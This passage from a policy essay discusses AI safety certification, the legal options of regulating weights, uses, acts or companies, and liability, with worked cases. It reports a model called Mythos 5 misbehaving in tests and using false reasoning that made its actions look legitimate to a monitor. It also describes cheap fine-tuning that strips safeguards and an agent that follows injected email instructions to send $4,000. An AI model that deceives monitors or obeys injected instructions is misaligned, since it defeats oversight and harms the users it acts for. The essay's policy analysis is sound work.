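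It would still be a mistake to dismiss such results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. That seems sensible for Mythos 5, which has already made much the same claim about a real maintainer. The 32% for GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret.

The institute has kept realistic testing but is adding fine-grained network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. This treats the tester as any other deployer should be treated. An agency should have to justify the risks of giving a hacking agent internet access before the test begins, as a drug company must before a clinical trial.

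### What a result can certify

Anyone who issues a safety certificate has to say what it covers and when it lapses. These terms differ for open weights, which others will modify, and hosted models, which the provider can change or withdraw.

| What the tester examined | Open weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What one exact file could do with the tester's methods; modified copies need their own tests | What one version could do, until the provider replaces it |
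| System | One deployer's harness and permissions | The provider's filters and tools; each customer's harness needs its own test |
| Conduct in use | What individual deployers record and choose to share | What the provider's logs show across many customers |

A tester can identify a weights file by its hash, a short code computed from its contents. A hash works better for certifying a model than for banning one, because anyone can change it by reordering the model's hidden units, which doesn't change how the model behaves. The reordered copy would evade a ban, but it would also lose its certificate until someone tested it again.

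The certificate would give little information about what people do with an open model after release. Gomes cites research in which ten training examples, costing under $0.20, were enough to undermine a model's safeguards. If each example had 500 tokens, one pass through them would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations on the 100-billion-parameter model above, less than a billionth of the operations used in its original training. Under the Commission's guidelines, only a significant modification makes someone the provider of the changed model, so the person who removes the safeguards may have none of a provider's duties.

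Testers should assume that someone will remove an open model's safeguards, and should try to make the model dangerous before its release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model of 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reported that even after adversarial fine-tuning, the model did not reach the level that OpenAI classes as high capability in biology or hacking. This result is much more useful than evidence that the unmodified model refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker would remove the refusals first. However, somebody may later make the model more capable with a better training method or harness, and nobody can recall the weights after their release.

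The attack in the research that Gomes cites also worked on a hosted OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune, so hosted providers that sell fine-tuning should test for it too. But these providers can inspect customers' training data, close an account or withdraw the altered version.

A hosted model's provider can also change the model, its standing instructions or its filters overnight. A certificate should state the version and configuration tested, and lapse after any change that could affect the test results. Requiring a full retest after every small correction would discourage providers from making corrections, so a regulator would have to let urgent fixes go ahead and require the tests soon afterwards.

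Providers of hosted models have records of how customers' agents behave, evidence that developers of open weights mostly lack. These records are only as good as the monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged the misconduct, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that compared the tool calls with the list of permitted targets would not have to rely on the model's account of what it was doing.

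## Arguments for placing duties on the artifact, the use, the act or the company

Safety tests protect people only if someone has to run them and act on the results. Legislators can attach that duty to the artifact (the weights file), to a use such as screening job applicants, to an act such as deleting a storage volume, or to the company that develops the model. They face the same choice when they write licensing and liability rules. Each option has serious defenders, who disagree partly about facts, such as how quickly rivals can match a dangerous model's capabilities.

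### Controlling the artifact

One argument for controlling model weights is that nobody can undo their publication. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would therefore rule out open release, but only for the most capable tier of models.

Some people who publish weights accept much of this. Tse and colleagues, several of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.AI, want developers of open models to set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities than hosted providers do, because hosted providers can reduce some of the risk with filters and account bans. Z.AI has a direct interest in where those limits are set. In September 2026, Anthropic argued that Z.AI's latest open model, GLM-5.3, posed a major cyberattack risk, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized reporting by MIT Technology Review.

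Irreversibility alone does not justify control, since nobody can withdraw a published textbook either. The argument for control also assumes that the weights would help attackers more than defenders. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter in July urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Amodei replied that broad access might well favour attackers, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but a defence would take years to build.

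In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) makes the opposite case for computer security. He argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, and that local open models may be the only affordable way to detect phishing on that scale. Both arguments could be right, because a software company can often distribute a fix much faster than a government can distribute a vaccine.

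The hardest premise to defend is that a restriction would keep the ability away from dangerous people. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a British government estimate that leading open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would not stop their release. Gomes warns that restrictions also push people towards channels regulators cannot see, citing a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is good evidence about office workers, but it only weakly supports conclusions about terrorists.

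Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using open models, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and concedes that the tests would have to be global to be effective.

### Regulating the use

If files spread despite legal restrictions, a government could focus on how people use them. Wang and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach, and they doubt that tests of a model alone can reveal most harms. A single model can write children's stories, draft contracts and suggest code. Parents worry about unsuitable content, lawyers about invented citations, and programmers about security flaws. The three uses share little except the model's technical properties, such as the amount of computation used to train it, and these reveal little about any of the harms.

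They also argue that technical rules invite evasion. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA, a particular laboratory technique. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, and bred crops with similar traits outside the rules. Some of these crops may be riskier than the ones the law was meant to control.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best available way to identify models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk. Their argument is reasonable if the threshold only decides which models a regulator examines first.

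Use-based rules are weakest against dangers that arise before anyone uses the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that if a model becomes deceptive during training, its users will rarely be able to tell, and may be its victims. Use-based rules also do little about a criminal who ignores them and runs an open model at home.

Such rules do not necessarily burden innovation less, either. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, insurance or other services. The bill counted small steps towards a decision as decisions. A company that advertised a job on social media might therefore have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. This is a strong criticism of the bill but a weaker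 one of the general approach, since legislators could limit the duty to final decisions.

### Judging the act

In the best-known argument for judging the act, Ayres and Balkin propose holding AI systems to objective standards of conduct. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if liability depended on blame, everyone who designed or operated an agent could blame the agent's autonomy. An objective standard prevents this and applies equally to open and hosted models.

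The approach assumes that making someone pay for harm will lead to better precautions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) objects that if nobody could practicably have prevented the harm, making the agent's owner pay deters nothing and may be unfair. It proposes "A-corps", companies through which AI agents would act and whose human owners could lose only what they had invested. But liability also compensates victims. An A-corp with only $10,000 could pay little to a stranger whose business its agent had wrecked, and it seems better for the person who profits from the agent to bear that loss than for the stranger to.

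Another assumption is that courts can identify what a careful person would have done. This is fairly easy when an administrator deletes a storage volume. It is harder when a provider answers millions of people a day with the same weights, because no person has ever done that job. Ramakrishnan, writing alone in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that negligence law suits such models better than the alternatives because it is flexible and takes account of the benefits that risky activities bring to others. That flexibility also means a company may not learn what care required until a jury decides.

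Liability for acts also applies after the harm is done. That is acceptable for a lost database but not for a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main duties should fall on large developers. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale, and Ball, a former White House adviser, now works at OpenAI. Their sample law would apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. Its duties could range from regular disclosures to close supervision like that of nuclear plants, and would cover security, staff vetting and internal use of models.

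One argument against placing duties on the model is that models change too quickly to serve as a legal category. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this type also perform better when they spend more computation on each answer, which a training threshold does not measure. The count is also open to dispute, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include, for example, failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data.

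Spending is a more stable measure, but it can miss a dangerous model that was cheap to develop. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed combining the two measures. Its rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. A small firm with a powerful model would therefore be exempt.

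Their second premise is that some dangers do not come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a spy might steal the method for training a powerful model. A developer might combine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biology knowledge with a weaker model that has it. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face supports this premise well, because it began inside the company and involved a model that nobody outside it could use.

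However, a model's risks also depend on how and where it is used. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that a provider may know a model best and still be badly placed to judge a particular action in a customer's business. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a bank whose use of a model may carry different risks in Frankfurt and London, which the developer probably cannot predict.

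The third premise is that regulators can supervise a handful of large firms much as they supervise banks. A developer could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to disregard such arrangements, and that with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities spread to smaller developers. Hedlin's figure of four to seven months makes this problem urgent.

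Supervision also has to be independent. ARI, an American advocacy group, says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would legally bind its members. Critics fear that the industry would capture it. Lawfare proposes guarding against this through careful design, including appeals to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

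### Letting responsibility follow control

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, proposes dividing the duties. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, websites that distribute models for the integrity of the files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He bases this division on road safety, where carmakers certify their cars, drivers need licences, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

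This fits the disk-space task better than any single target, but it lets every company blame another. Wang and colleagues add that once a business has fine-tuned a model and built it into a larger system, a court may be unable to separate the original component from the later changes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who controls each layer of a system, which would identify the right defendant when a fault lies in one layer but would help less when two layers work properly alone and fail together.

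How much a victim recovers also depends on how liability is divided between the companies. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that divides responsibility between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases according to their relative fault. Suppose a court assigned 70% of the fault to a bankrupt deployer. If each company owed only its own share, the victim would recover only the developer's 30%. If the law instead let her claim the full amount from either company and left them to settle the shares between themselves, as the EU's product liability directive does, she could recover everything from the developer.

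### Four criteria

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Darapaneni and colleagues draw on later work by the economist Steven Shavell to warn that if several parties can each reduce the risk, any party the law leaves out will do too little to reduce it.

For example, suppose the accounting firm expects to lose $1,000 a year from bad deletions. A $200 approval step would halve that loss to $500. The provider could then halve it again, to $250, by spending $50 to train the model to check volumes before deleting them. Each precaution saves more than it costs, but if only the firm is liable, the provider has no direct reason to spend the $50. The firm could offer to pay for the training, though a small customer can rarely negotiate with a large provider. Calabresi's principle therefore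 sometimes supports more than one duty.

Regulators of dangerous materials have long considered reversibility. Wang and colleagues note that rules on biological and nuclear weapons rely on the precautionary principle, which favours acting before the evidence is complete. The Fifth Circuit reasoned similarly when it kept the Liberator files offline.

Regulators must also be able to observe what a rule covers. Koonin (2026) considers rules for domestic uses of AI broadly feasible, but argues that frontier development is much harder to verify than earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. Stout compares weights with quantum computers, whose bulky refrigeration equipment is easy to trace. Someone can copy weights across a border in seconds.

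The last criterion, the burden on speech and research, comes from cases such as *Bernstein* and from the needs of researchers. Some research requires direct access to the weights, and a law can block that access without mentioning it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Untangling AI Openness* that SB 1047 would have imposed post-release duties that no open-weight developer could fulfil. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), however, argues that the procedures in approval rules would give developers enough legal protection even if the First Amendment covers language models.

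### The criteria applied to four cases

Suppose tests show that a new open-weight model would make it much easier for an amateur to produce a deadly virus. The developer can prevent this harm by not publishing the weights, but nobody can prevent it once they are public. A regulator can also examine one model before release far more easily than thousands of copies later. Researchers would lose a useful model, but the danger justifies a duty on the artifact.

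Buytaert would rarely block a release, and only if publication made catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and blocking it meaningfully reduced the danger. Blocking would be unlikely to reduce the danger much if a foreign developer were about to publish an equivalent model. A six-month delay could still help people repair software, but it would help much less against a biological virus. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends staged releases in less clear cases, so that a developer can test both the model and society's defences before publishing the weights, which is irreversible.

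**A hosted model that gives hazardous technical help.** Suppose a customer spends several weeks asking a hosted model how to make a nerve agent. The provider can intervene most easily because it can see the account, the payments and the pattern of questions. It can close the account but cannot take back instructions it has already sent. A regulator can inspect the provider's monitoring. The duty should therefore fall on the company's conduct, although strict filters would also obstruct legitimate chemists, and monitoring intrudes on private conversations.

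A provider that is well placed to detect misuse can still miss it. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer, so the provider would have to notice the links between accounts.

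**Generated code that fails inside a medical device.** Suppose a manufacturer uses a coding assistant to write software for a drug pump. The code removes commas from numbers, treating them as thousands separators. A nurse in Germany, where people write decimals with a comma, enters 2,5 millilitres an hour, and the pump delivers 25. The manufacturer knew what the code was for and where it would sell the pump, and testing one number with a decimal comma would have exposed the fault. Correcting the software afterwards cannot undo a dose a patient has already received. A regulator can test the finished pump with little restriction on speech or research.

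These facts support placing duties on the use. Separating the components is also easier here than with a fine-tuned model, because an investigator can find the faulty line and may be able to trace it to the assistant. If the assistant often made this mistake and its provider knew, there would be a good argument for making the provider share the cost.

Suppose a man asks his agent to renew a $40 magazine subscription, but the agent follows hidden instructions in a fraudulent email and sends $4,000 to a stranger. *Acting with AI* (2026) lists authorization and deviation from the assigned task among the factors that matter for agents, and both point to a problem here. A careful human assistant would have asked before paying a hundred times the expected price.

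A spending limit in the harness would have prevented the loss at almost no cost, so whoever designed the payment tool should have to provide one. The man should bear some responsibility only if he deliberately raised the limit. The duty is best placed on the act of paying, by requiring confirmation of large or unusual payments. A payment leaves a record that an investigator can examine, and a bank may be able to stop it if the man notices it quickly. Confirming only these payments would also be much less burdensome than approving every tool call, which would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent.

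### What each category can support

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after weights become public, but only at the right chokepoints. Just Security says the controls are difficult to apply to outputs because officials designed them for separate transfers between known parties, whereas a model generates answers on demand for users who may be anonymous. Export officials have even less to control with tool calls, because most tool calls instruct software without transferring restricted technology.

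| | Export rules | Liability | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Can support a licence before a closed file goes abroad. Cannot recall published copies. | Can support a claim against a commercial developer for a defective component. Later changes make the cause hard to prove. | Can support a check for dangerous abilities before release. Better harnesses or further training may reveal more. |
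| **Outputs** | Can support limits on specific controlled information. Providers cannot describe future answers in a licence application. | Can support claims over false statements, and over faulty code in a finished product. The applicable law depends on who reads or runs the output. | Can support measurements of how often answers are hazardous or code is insecure. Test questions may differ from real requests. |
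| **Tool calls** | Can support control of a call that sends restricted files abroad. Most calls transfer nothing that the rules cover. | Can support claims over careless permissions. Several companies may blame each other, and financial losses often go uncompensated. | Can support checks of an agent with its actual tools and permissions. The result lapses when someone changes them. |
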